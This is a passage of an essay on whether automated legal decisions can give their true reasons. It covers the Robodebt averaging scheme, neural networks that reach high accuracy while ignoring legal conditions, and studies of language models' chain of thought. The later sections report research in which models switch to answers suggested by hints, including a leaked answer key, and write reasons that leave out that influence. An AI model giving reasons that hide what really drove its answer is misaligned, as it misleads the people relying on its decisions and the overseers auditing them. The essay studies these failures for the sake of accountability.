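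The newer systems require similar choices. Article 10 allows the processing of sensitive data only under certain conditions, and Bouche-Pillon and colleagues infer that processing is otherwise forbidden. They add that prohibition as a separate rule, and another rule giving the permission priority over it. This reading is sensible, but they had to supply it themselves. They extracted their rules by hand and hope to automate the work with natural-language software, including language models. If they use language models, a neural network will interpret the statute to produce the rules that the symbolic system applies.

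Case-based systems have the same problem when assigning factors. Bench-Capon counts security measures as evidence both that information was valuable and that its owner kept it secret, partly because his model would otherwise give the wrong result in *Bribed*. He defends the choice with a real case about the recipe for the drink Lynchburg Lemonade, in which the court held that a recipe can be a trade secret even if others could easily copy it. He gives that defence in his article, but a user of the program would see only the factor.

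Testing the software does not remove the need for such a defence. The Dutch model builders check that the system uses every input, that every variable gets a value and that no rule contains contradictory conditions. These checks find faults inside the model, but a model that consistently misread the statute would pass them all.

### Vague terms and conflicting rules

Some terms in the Act have no definition to encode. For example, an applicant for naturalisation as a British citizen must be "of good character", which the Act does not define. Sergot and colleagues left such terms to the user. The program can assume the condition is met and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They pointed out that these terms appear only at the lowest level of the Act, below a large structure of definitions that the program can handle.

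Vague terms may take up little of a statute and still decide many of the disputed cases. In the police-data system, the user enters true or false for whether processing is necessary. Suppose an officer wants to share a suspect's medical records and ticks "true". The trace will record that the processing was necessary and continue to the next condition. The suspect's lawyer would have to question the officer to find out why he thought it was necessary and whether he had considered sharing less.

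A numerical input can also depend on a judgment that the trace doesn't show. For the man who lives 47 miles from the hospital in a straight line and 53 by road, an official using a program that asks only for the distance in miles settles the claim by choosing which figure to enter. The trace will show a correct comparison with 50. An encoder could avoid this by asking for an address and fixing the method of measurement in the code. The method would still be the encoder's choice, but it would be visible and the same for everyone.

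Conflicts are harder to encode in advance. A programmer who foresaw a case like *Riggs v. Palmer* could add the principle against profiting from one's own wrong as an exception to the statute on wills, but she would have to decide how far the exception reaches. If she didn't foresee it, her program would award the estate to the murderer and print a complete trace of its reasoning.

In the system Bouche-Pillon and colleagues describe, if one rule permits an action, another forbids it, and no priority rule settles the conflict, the system stops, reports a contradiction and prompts the user to choose which rule should prevail. It adds the answer as a temporary rule and refers it to an expert for approval. This is more transparent than choosing between the rules automatically, and later traces will include the new priority. The expert's reasons for it will be available only if someone writes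 them down.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 an automated Australian scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. It did not need a neural network. It followed a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat with a calculator, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

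1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. Compare the result with the income that the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to show that she did not under-report.
5. If she does not show this, demand repayment of the benefit attributed to the difference.

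Let $Y$ be the annual income, $r_t$ the income reported for fortnight $t$, and $B(i)$ the benefit payable to someone with a fortnightly income of $i$. The debt is then the following sum over the fortnights on benefits in which the average exceeds the reported income:

$$D = \sum_{t:\, Y/26 > r_t} \big[B(r_t) - B(Y/26)\big]$$

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The procedure therefore attributes $1,000 of unreported income to every fortnight on benefits, or $13,000 in total.

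The size of the debt depends on the rules of the benefit. To keep the numbers simple, take an invented benefit that pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. With no income she was entitled to the full $500. With $1,000 she would have been entitled to only $50:

$$B(1000) = 500 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 50$$

The procedure would produce a repayment demand of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850, even though she owes nothing on her actual income.

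In a printed trace of this calculation, her annual income and the division would both be correct. The mistake is the premise that she earned one twenty-sixth of the total every fortnight, which holds only for people with steady earnings. An analysis of the period on Austaxpolicy, an Australian site about tax and welfare policy, reports that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income, and that most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of the year.

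Inviting the woman to respond did not correct the faulty premise. If she could not find old payslips, or never saw the letter, the procedure treated her silence as confirmation. Negation as failure also draws a conclusion from missing evidence, but here the missing evidence was her proof that she had not earned the money, and the conclusion was that she owed a debt.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, it found that averaging did not follow the Social Security Act 1991's method for calculating income, often gave wrong results, and led to demands that distressed recipients and their dependants. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair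 nor legal". By the time the Commission reported, the government had stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, cancelled the earlier demands and agreed to repay the money it had collected.

In Wróblewski's terms, a Robodebt demand could have internal justification without external justification. It followed from the encoded rule and the tax data, but the Act did not support the rule. A trace to an encoded rule therefore does not show that the law supports the decision. Step 3 holds without qualification only for the part of the chain inside the program.

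Written rules had a real advantage in this case, because averaging was explicit enough for lawyers to assess before the scheme had raised any debts. In 2014, the Department of Social Services received advice that using averaging to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with the legislation. If a neural network had scored people for likely overpayment, the lawyers would have had no instruction to divide by 26 that they could question.

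The advantage depended on officials passing on the legal advice. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles to it. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating in line with legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme continued until after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Anyone who checked only the calculations would have found them correct, because the evidence against the scheme was in the legal advice.

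Honest officials can also be unsure how to encode an income rule. In *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined a different method, income apportionment, after the agencies reported a problem with how they had used it before the law changed in December 2020. An appeal in the Federal Court of Australia concerned Youth Allowance, a payment for young people. The law counts income in the fortnight in which it is "first earned, derived or received", but the records that would have shown in which of two fortnights the claimant earned some of his income no longer existed. The court had to consider whether the authority could ignore income that he had certainly received. A programmer encoding the rule before the judgment would have had to choose an answer, and that choice would have appeared in every later trace as the law.

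## Correct outcomes without the rule

A neural network trained on decided claims doesn't need anyone to choose a reading of the statute and write it down. It learns whatever pattern separates the granted claims in its training data from the refused ones. That pattern may be the legal rule or something else that usually gives the same result.

The difference between the two matters for step 4 of the argument, that neural networks cannot supply the operative reasons for their decisions. The hospital benefit is a good first test because its rule is known.

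### Bench-Capon's experiment

Bench-Capon used an invented benefit because, he argued, people cannot judge a network's rationale in an area of law they do not understand well. He wrote a program to generate claims and decide them by the benefit's six conditions. Half of the 2,400 training claims met all six. The program divided the other 1,200 into six equal groups and made each group fail a different condition. It filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these claims failed other conditions as well. When Steging and colleagues generated claims in the same way for their replication, the refused claims failed 4.1 conditions on average.

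Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden (middle) layers. On 2,000 new claims from the same program, the networks gave the correct outcome in 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of cases. He thought this accuracy might be good enough even for a legal application.

He then tested conditions one at a time. For pensionable age, he created claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both sexes. The output should be 0 below pensionable age and 1 from then on. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 at every age, so they would have awarded this pensioners' benefit even to children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the pensionable ages of men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest score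 of the three on the ordinary test.

The distance condition had no effect in any of the three networks. Their output stayed near 1 for in-patients and out-patients at every distance. The woman of 62 fails only that condition, so all three would have granted her claim.

### How a network can skip two conditions

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with some arithmetic. Suppose a network checks only some of the conditions and assumes that claimants meet the rest. It will decide every valid claim correctly. It will wrongly grant an invalid claim only if the claimant happens to meet all the conditions that it checks. Bench-Capon assumed that random facts satisfy any given condition half the time. If the network checks $k$ of the six conditions, the number of wrongly granted claims out of 2,400 is then:

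$$200\,(6-k)\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

The first part is the number of claims the program generated to fail an unchecked condition. The second is the chance that such a claim meets all $k$ checked conditions. Checking one condition leaves 500 mistakes, checking two leaves 200, checking three leaves 75, and checking four leaves 25. Checking four therefore gives a score of almost 99 per cent, which is very close to what the networks achieved.

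The true odds in the replication were even more forgiving. Steging and colleagues drew savings from the range 0 to 10,000, for example, so a random claimant was below the capital limit only about three times in ten. From the ranges they list, the chance that random facts satisfy the contribution, spouse, absence and capital conditions together is:

$$\frac{6}{32}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{10}\approx 0.014$$

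The program made 400 of the 2,400 claims fail the age or distance condition. By this calculation, only about six of those 400 met the other four conditions. Every other refusal in the training data could be explained without age or distance, so learning these two conditions would hardly have reduced the network's total error in training.

Bench-Capon confirmed his explanation with a second test set, in which every refused claim failed exactly one condition. The scores dropped to between 72 and 77 per cent. A network that applied four conditions correctly and treated the other two as always met would have scored 83 per cent on this test, so his networks must also have applied some of those four poorly.

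### Better cases and more cases

He then trained the networks again on claims in which every refused claim failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never scored much above 80 per cent. The other two scored about 98 per cent on claims of the same kind, and their treatment of age improved considerably. The gap between men and women was now the correct five years, but women qualified at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early.

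The network could make this mistake and still score 98 per cent. Only a twelfth of the test claims failed on age. If the ages ran evenly from 0 to 100, about a quarter of those claimants fell into the 15-year band where the network went wrong, which is about 2 per cent of all the test claims.

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with current software and added larger training sets of 50,000 claims. They also built one test set for age and another for distance, each with 40,000 claimants who met the other five conditions. These are the average scores over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer, in per cent:

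| Training claims | Ordinary test | Refusals failing one condition | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, refusals usually failing several conditions | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400, refusals failing exactly one | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, refusals usually failing several conditions | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000, refusals failing exactly one | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

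The scores of 52 and 50 are poor, because a program that refused everyone would score 57.5 per cent on the age test and 50 per cent on the distance test.

Choosing better training claims helped much more than adding ordinary ones, which improved the results only a little. The network trained on 2,400 well-chosen claims did much better on age and distance than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary claims. When trained on 50,000 well-chosen claims, the network changed its output at age 60 for women and 65 for men, as the rule requires.

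Of the two networks trained on 2,400 claims, the one that ignored age and distance scored higher on the ordinary test, so an authority that looked only at the first column would choose the wrong one.

Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. Networks of the same kind learned both conditions, scoring about 98 per cent or more on each. This counts against the strongest reading of step 4, because it shows that these networks can learn the distance rule. They failed to follow it in the full version because they could fit the training data almost as well without it.

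### A real statute

The same thing happened with real law. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code set out when someone who has caused damage must pay for it. Among other things, the act must be unlawful and imputable to the person, for instance because it was his fault. Steging and colleagues reduced these articles to a formula with ten yes-or-no facts, which allows 1,024 cases.

Networks trained on 5,000 examples, which covered all the possible cases, gave perfect or nearly perfect results. This proves little, because a table listing every case would do as well. The more realistic experiment trained networks on only 500 examples, which covered about 35 per cent of the possible cases. The network with three hidden layers still scored 98 per cent on the ordinary test.

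On cases that depended on imputability, the same network scored 91 per cent. A program that always answered "liable" would have scored 87.5 per cent, because the act was imputable in that share of the cases. Where the act was not imputable, the network's output averaged 0.875 when it should have been 0, so a person sued over an act the law does not impute to him would usually have lost. Steging and colleagues concluded that the networks had largely ignored imputability.

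### Testing for a rule that someone already knows

From these experiments Steging and colleagues drew a method for testing the rationale of any trained system:

1. Measure its accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if the accuracy is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the law to design test cases that isolate one element of the rule at a time.
3. Compare the system's outputs on those cases with the outputs that the rule requires.

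They compare this to how programmers check each software component separately. If a system fails, its developers can add training cases whose outcomes depend on the missing element. The method needs no access to the weights, so an authority could use it on a system bought from a supplier.

It needs someone who already knows the rule. Bench-Capon could see that 45 was the wrong age only because he had written 60 into the program. He also noted that people who don't know the conditions can't tell which kind of training data they have. He suggested that real claims might resemble his better set, since people tend to apply only if they have some chance of qualifying. But this assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions.

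This is a problem for the hope that networks could handle open-textured terms. It is impossible to write a complete set of tests for "good character" if nobody can say exactly what it requires. Lawyers could still test the parts they agree on, for example that an applicant's character does not depend on her postcode.

Bench-Capon could not solve this problem by inspecting the network. Nothing in the raw weights suggested that sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts. He also trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as the input and the facts as the output, to see which facts went with entitlement. Marriage and absence from the UK stood out clearly, but two irrelevant facts ranked above sex. Distance and patient type did not stand out at all, because either can take any value in a valid claim as long as the combination is right.

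Newer tools have a similar limit. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), the same researchers applied SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques that estimate how much each input contributes to an output. These showed which facts influenced the networks, but a network could use the right facts and still have an unsound rationale. The network that put women's pensionable age at 45, for example, used both age and sex.

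All these tests used tidy artificial data. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried the method on messier data, generated from a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Testing and retraining still improved both performance and rationale. However, legal experts had designed the model that generated the cases, so the rule was still known in advance.

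### What predictors of court rulings rely on

The benefit networks each had fewer than 2,000 weights, and larger networks trained on real cases may behave differently. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined a network built on LegalBERT, a language model for legal text. The network predicted from the facts of a case whether the Court had found a violation of the Convention. It scored 81 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives each outcome equal weight.

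Much of that score came from paragraph numbers. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, the same network scored 51.

The reason is how the Court lays out its documents. If it admits a case, a section on procedure comes before the facts, so the facts begin at a higher paragraph number. If it rejects an application as inadmissible, for example because it arrived too late, the facts usually have low paragraph numbers. The dataset labelled inadmissible applications "no violation", and they made up 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases. The paragraph numbers therefore helped predict the label, though no judge would treat them as a reason for a decision.

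Single words had a similar effect. The facts of inadmissible cases almost always opened with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case in which the Court had found a violation reversed the prediction. The researchers also found that the length of the facts and the identity of the accused state predicted the outcome, although neither had any bearing on the law.

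The researchers tested how far the network relied on relevant facts by comparing the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions with those an expert on the Court had marked as relevant. About 30 per cent matched, against 28 per cent for paragraphs chosen at random. These figures are rough because the techniques for measuring influence are unreliable and the expert marked only a small sample of cases.

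The researchers then removed the paragraph numbers and trained the network in a way that penalised it for encoding the state, the length or the suspect words. The match rose to 34 per cent, and the prediction score stayed at about 82. As with the benefit networks, the score barely reflected the change in what the predictions were based on.

A further problem is that courts write judgments after deciding, so the wording can give away the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using short summaries meant to leave out the result. Their best interpretable model was a simple statistical model that weighted 5,000 three-word phrases. They used a language model to identify 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only those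 200 phrases scored 56 on macro-F1, compared with 62 for the full model and about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries.

The full model may not have depended on the giveaways, because it still scored almost 62 when Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and trained it again. Their list was imperfect, though. A law professor who checked a sample agreed with the language model's choices only 53 per cent of the time, and one of the listed phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of claim than a leaked result. The remaining text may have helped the model because it was legally relevant or because it contained giveaways that nobody had spotted, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

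### Language models that have the rule in front of them

A current language model does not need to discover the rule from decided cases, because an official can put the text of the rule in the prompt. The same kind of test can then help show whether the model applies every part of the rule.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested seven models on puzzles about witnesses. The rule was to believe a witness unless there was testimony that the witness was lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not conclude that the train is late. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, the model should believe Alice again.

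In a simple chain like this, the answer is "yes" for an odd number of witnesses and "no" for an even number. GPT-4o scored 72 per cent overall, but it did well on odd chains, including long ones, and badly on even chains of four or more witnesses. It tended to accept the first statement, often on the ground that nothing supported the witnesses who attacked it, although the rule did not require support.

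In a harder version, several witnesses could attack the first one, and the correct answer was "yes" in only 9 per cent of puzzles. Always answering "no" would have beaten all six models that attempted the full set. The seventh, o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved all 75 of the simple chains it tried and 92 per cent of a selection of hard puzzles. Every mistake it made was a "yes" that should have been "no". All seven models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but an average score can still hide one-sided errors.

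*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports more favourable results. It compared how language models and people judge whether someone has broken a rule. Like people's answers, the models' answers depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose. Changes to the instructions and the answer scale, which should have made no difference, also shifted the answers, but the effect of wording and purpose remained. This matters for cases like Fuller's truck, where a rule's wording and purpose conflict.

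More recent models also have trouble with some rules. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Leading models correctly decided all 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement in UK immigration law. But in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios wrong under an invented statute on spacecraft certification. The researchers ran each of those seven another ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. All three researchers work for Aethis, which is deploying a rival rule engine, so they have an interest in finding such failures, but they have published their scenarios and code.

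Although the model scored 90 per cent here, applicants who depended on certain exceptions would therefore have lost every time. Most applicants would have received the correct answer every time, so the 10 per cent risk of error was not shared equally. Instructions that drew attention to the exceptions reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four, but the model then wrongly approved 20 others and so made more errors overall.

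When Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April, most of the seven failures had disappeared, though the model had the same name and they knew of no announced update. This was an improvement, but an authority that had tested the model in March would no longer have known which exceptions it applied correctly.

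## Whether a language model's written reasons are the ones it decided on

Unlike the benefit networks and the predictors of court rulings, a language model can write reasons that cite the law. Many current models write step-by-step text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For the woman of 62, that text might go through the six conditions and end in a refusal under the distance rule. If such text reliably contained the considerations that produced a decision, step 4 of the argument would be false for language models.

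Even when a model writes its reasons before its verdict, it may not have based the verdict on them. It computes each new word from all the preceding text, including both the claim and its own reasoning. The word "refused" may depend on the sentence about distance, but it may also depend directly on a detail of the claim that does not appear in the reasoning, such as her age.

### What faithfulness requires

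Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it matches what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this into four requirements. For the woman's refusal they come to this:

1. Each step should matter. If someone could change "out-patient" to "in-patient" in the text and the model would still refuse, that step did no work.
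2. The refusal should result from the reasoning, and not from something else that the reasoning was written to fit.
3. The text should leave out no important influence.
4. The reasoning should be sound by the standards of logic and law.

They relax the last requirement, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately. They also don't expect the text to describe every computation, only the ones that mattered. Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold officials to much the same standard.

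The third requirement is especially hard to meet. If the woman's age influenced the refusal but the text mentions only the distance rule, the text is unfaithful even though everything in it is true.

Researchers cannot yet directly read a large model's computation and compare it with the reasons the model writes, although they are working on methods for this. Most tests therefore rely on the model's inputs and outputs. A researcher can introduce something meant to influence the answer and check whether the written reasons mention it, or change the written reasoning, the facts or the law and check whether the answer changes.

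### Planting an influence

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early test with planted influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whatever answer the model had chosen.

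Models trained to reason at length mention such influences more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which does not have this training. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent.

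*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model then judged whether, in each of these cases, the model had acknowledged in its reasoning that it relied on the hint.

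The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. The reasoning acknowledged the illicit answer key in 79 per cent of cases, the professor in 54 per cent, and the model's own supposed earlier answer in only 36 per cent.

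That last figure suggests that if an authority asks a model to reconsider a refusal and the file contains the first decision, the model may follow that decision and write reasons that never mention it.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young also used a looser method that accepted certain key phrases, which raised the rate for the professor hint from 54 to 97 per cent. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without identifying his opinion as the deciding factor. An official's file can have the same defect if she records her manager's view and then justifies the same result on other grounds. Differences in counting may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test and 39 in the earlier one. Young adds that his hints were more explicit and that the supplier may have updated the model.

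Reasoning models write a long working text and then a separate answer for the user, and they can acknowledge an influence in the working text but leave it out of the answer. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87 per cent of the working texts but only 29 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A refusal letter corresponds to the answer, so a claimant who received only the letter would usually not learn of the influence, even when the working text recorded it.

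A perfect score on such tests would not establish faithfulness, because a model's written reasons might include every hint that researchers plant but omit influences that nobody tested for, such as a claimant's postcode.

### Changing the written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer without further reasoning. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

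In one question, 30 per cent of an invented people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the people have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong option, so its answer depended on that reasoning.

That was not true of every task. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of science questions it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasons. The reasoning had its second-largest effect on logic questions from China's civil service examination, where the answer often depended on it but accuracy improved by only one percentage point.

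Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped for reasons other than its stated content. Replacing it with a row of dots did not improve the answers, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words.

On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could already answer without the written reasoning. On addition problems, models also relied less on the written reasoning when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

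These models are now old, and their reasoning averaged only four sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe how the model reached its answers. An answer that stays the same when the written reasoning changes probably did not depend on that reasoning, but a changed answer shows only that the reasoning had some effect, and other things may have contributed.

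### Arguments that change with the question

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without planted hints or edited reasoning, both of which are artificial. They asked ordinary questions in two opposite forms, such as whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river.

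Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same reasoning, the answer to the second question is yes, but the model answered no in most of its responses. In the example that Arcuschin and colleagues print, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model applied a different standard each time, like the official who switched between road and straight-line distance.

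The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one version than on the other, and if the error matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

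Those low rates are encouraging, but Arcuschin and colleagues point out that consistent answers are necessary for faithfulness and do not prove it. A model that marked down every claimant under 65 would be perfectly consistent, whatever reasons it wrote. They also acknowledge that the inconsistent pairs may arise because a question's wording can affect which facts a model recalls. They think this is only part of the explanation, partly because signs of the lean were detectable inside the models before the reasoning began.

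### Removing the grounds of a refusal

Clinical trials use lists of conditions to decide which patients to admit, much as the hospital benefit does with claimants. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests language models that read a patient's record, decide whether the patient is eligible, and name any conditions that rule the patient out. The researchers rewrote the records of rejected patients so that the named conditions no longer applied, and asked the models again. If those conditions were a model's only reasons for rejecting a patient, it should now have found the patient eligible.

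GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65 per cent. LLMMatch, a matching system, had the lowest rate, at 48.9 per cent. Asking the system to list every change the patient would need did not ensure that the listed reasons determined the decision.

If a model still refuses after its stated reasons are removed, those reasons may have had no influence, or they may have been only some of the real ones. Arunkumar V notes that common tests of explanations cannot properly diagnose a refusal that has several independent grounds.

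The figures come from a paper that proposes a rival system, which derives its decisions from formal conditions. The researchers also used a language model to check the rewritten records, and it may have passed some that still contained a real obstacle.

### Replacing the law

None of these tests changes the principle at the top of the chain. Suppose Parliament reversed the distance rule for out-patients, so that their spouses qualified only if they lived less than 50 miles away. The woman of 62 would then be entitled to the benefit. A model that had refused her because of the distance rule should change its verdict when given the new rule and the same facts.

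Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a test of this type in October 2026. They used seven open-weight models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, one of them built for legal reasoning. The prompt told each model to reason step by step and name the authority it relied on. The researchers then replaced that authority, kept the facts fixed, and recorded whether the verdict changed. They used four datasets:

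- ECHR contains the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one comparison, the model decided whether the facts violated Article 8 of the Convention, on private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.
- SCOTUS contains opinions of the US Supreme Court. The model decided whether an opinion concerned criminal procedure, for example, and then whether it concerned economic activity. As the researchers concede, a subject category is hardly a legal authority.
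- ContractNLI contains confidentiality agreements. The model decided whether an agreement imposed one particular obligation, and then whether it imposed a different one.
- CaseHOLD contains excerpts from US judgments with the holding of a cited case blanked out. The model chose the right holding from five options, before and after the researchers changed the cited case's name to "Doe v. Roe".

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs. Their verdicts followed the authority much less reliably. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models, in per cent:

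| Dataset | What the researchers replaced | Verdict changed, ordinary sample | Verdict changed, cases where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Article of the Convention | 31.0 to 65.5 | 21.4 to 53.3 |
| SCOTUS | Subject category | 30.0 to 76.7 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| ContractNLI | Contractual obligation | 43.3 to 50.0 | 50.0 to 66.7 |
| CaseHOLD | Name of the precedent | 0.0 to 21.7 | Not tested |

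The high rates of naming an authority are unsurprising because, outside CaseHOLD, the question contained the authority and the prompt required the model to name one. A model could comply by repeating a few words from the question.

The ordinary samples are hard to interpret because even a model that applies the law perfectly will sometimes give the same verdict under both articles. If prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without his consent, the facts may well violate Article 8 but not Article 3, so the verdict should change. If the facts violate neither article, "no violation" is correct for both.

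Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a further test on cases where the correct answers differ. For the Convention, these are cases where the facts violate exactly one of the two articles. A model that always applied the named article correctly would change its verdict in every such case. None of the models tested came close to this, and the best model on the Convention cases changed its verdict in only about half of them.

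Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. When the correct answers differ, a model that gives the same verdict twice has got exactly one of them wrong, perhaps because it took the article seriously and misjudged it. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it will change its verdict with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The second term covers cases where the model gets both answers wrong. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the two terms add up to 68 per cent. The highest rates on SCOTUS and ContractNLI are close to that, so ordinary error could account for most of the shortfall there. The rates on the Convention cases are well below 68 per cent. Qwen3-8B was right in 89 per cent of the ordinary Article 8 cases that it answered, so it would be expected to change its verdict in about 80 per cent of the cases where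 the correct answers differ, but it did so in 48 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the model's accuracy on Article 3 may have been lower.

The CaseHOLD result is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, although it looks like the worst of the four. The surrounding text stayed in place, and a lawyer could often pick the right holding from it without knowing the case's name. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant, and they base their conclusion mainly on the other three datasets.

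The models did respond to the law to some extent. In the five models tested, rewording the question changed between 14 and 23 per cent of verdicts, while replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed between 31 and 59 per cent. Two of the models changed more verdicts when the replacement was a made-up article than when it was Article 3. This may not count against them, since half of the sample did violate Article 8 and a careful model should find no violation of an article that does not exist. The researchers call the result mixed.

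The audit tested each model on only 30 cases per comparison, and on 12 or fewer for the ContractNLI cases where the answers differ. One model's rate of 31 per cent has a confidence interval from 14 to 48 per cent, so the ranking of the models means little. Replacing an article also changes the question, and no version of the test fully separates the two effects. The audit included no frontier model. The model with 70 billion parameters changed its verdict in 77 per cent of the SCOTUS cases, the highest rate of all, but in only 40 per cent of the Convention cases.

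An authority therefore cannot learn from the audit how often the best current models ignore the law they cite. But the audit shows that a correct citation is poor evidence that the verdict depended on the cited law, and the authority can run the audit's test on any model before relying on its letters.

### Whether chain of thought counts as explanation

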